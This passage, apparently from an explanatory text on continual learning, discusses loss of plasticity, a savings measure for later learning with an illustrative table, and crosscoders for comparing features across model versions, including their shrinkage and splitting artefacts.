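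Language models show signs of a related problem. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After the same kind of instruction training, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2 percent worse on several benchmarks. Springer and colleagues attribute this to weights that had become more sensitive to change. The worse performance may therefore reflect fragility rather than an inability to learn the new task.

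### Measuring the speed of later learning

To test for development, an investigator has to separate these opposing effects. One useful measure is the proportion of examples that earlier learning saves:

savings = (n₀ − n) / n₀

Here n is the number of examples the experienced learner needs to reach a chosen score on a new task, and n₀ is the number the comparison learner needs. As with the agents' notes, a learner that starts with a higher score may need fewer examples even if it learns no faster, so the investigator should also match the starting scores or compare whole learning curves.

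The choice of comparison learner matters just as much. Suppose three copies of a network learn the same new task. The first has no earlier training. The second has trained on earlier tasks with a shared structure. The third has trained for just as long on the same items as the second, but with the pairings shuffled to remove the structure. The numbers below are invented.

| Earlier training | Examples needed for the new task |
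|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Structured tasks | 300 |
| The same items, shuffled | 500 |

The structured copy needs 25 percent fewer examples than the fresh copy. But the shuffled copy needs 100 more examples than the fresh one, so long training itself slows later learning. The structured copy needs 40 percent fewer examples than the shuffled copy. Without the shuffled copy for comparison, loss of plasticity would hide part of the benefit of structured training, and a larger loss could hide all of it.

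The shuffled copy is an imperfect control because random pairings are harder to fit, so they may damage the network more than structured tasks would. The investigator should check that the two copies have similar numbers of inactive units and similar weight sizes. Even then, savings cannot show that the structured copy re-encoded anything. She still has to compare the representations, because the copy could be learning quickly by re-weighting features it had from the start, as in lazy training.

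### Comparing features with a crosscoder

A crosscoder is a tool for comparing the internal states of two networks feature by feature. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2024. It learns a shared dictionary of features, such as "text in French" or "a request to refuse", from the states of two versions of a model reading the same text. If h_old and h_new are those states, the crosscoder calculates a strength fᵢ for each feature from both of them, then tries to rebuild each:

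h_old ≈ Σ fᵢ·dᵢ_old

h_new ≈ Σ fᵢ·dᵢ_new

The strength fᵢ is the same in both sums, but each version has its own direction dᵢ for the feature. If the two directions have similar lengths, the versions share the feature. If dᵢ_old is close to zero, the feature appears to be new. A change in a shared feature's direction may be a sign of re-encoding.

In 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues used crosscoders to compare the original Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. They found features specific to the chat version, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. Intervening on some of these features changed the model's behaviour.

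In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared copies of language models saved at different points in training. They tracked when grammatical features appeared, persisted or disappeared, and estimated when each feature began to affect the model's answers. This method is closer to what a study of continual updating needs, because it follows each model over time and tests whether the model uses a feature as well as whether the feature is present.

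In 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken extended the method to models with different architectures and reserved part of the dictionary for features found in only one model. One feature they found was a mechanism in GPT-OSS-20B for refusing requests that involve copyright.

Crosscoders can also make a feature look new when the old model already had it. Minder and colleagues found two ways this happens, both caused by a penalty the original method uses to keep few features active.

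The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes C to a model's state and the crosscoder rebuilds it with strength u. It minimises the error plus a penalty on strength:

(C − u)² + λu

The best strength for a feature with contribution C is u = C − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.6, a feature that contributes 0.25 in the old model and 1 in the new one gets strengths of 0 and 0.7. The crosscoder then reports it as a new feature, even though the update only amplified an existing one.

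The second error is splitting, where the crosscoder may represent a single concept as an old feature that vanished and a new one that appeared. The penalty for one shared feature is the sum of its strengths in the two models, which is the same as the penalty for two separate features, so it does little to favour the shared one. Minder and colleagues reduced both errors with BatchTopK, which limits how many features can be active instead of penalising their strength. Two separate features then use up twice as much of the limit as one shared feature.

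They also developed a direct check for features that appear to be new. It measures how much of each model's state the feature's direction can explain, regardless of the strength the crosscoder assigned to that feature. If the direction explains about as much in the old model as in the new one, the feature was already there.

A feature that passes this check may still be only a stored fact, like a new feature for Zorvathine. Evidence of reorganisation would have to come from familiar items, for example a change in how iron and mercury activate a shared feature for melting.

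The sleep framework would suit the test proposed for Zorvathine because each sleep has a clear beginning and end. An investigator could train one crosscoder on copies of the model saved before and after a sleep, and another on copies of a model that slept after reading unrelated text. She would then cancel the changes to familiar items to see whether later learning slows down. As a control, she should cancel equally large but unrelated changes in another copy, in case the intervention itself does damage.
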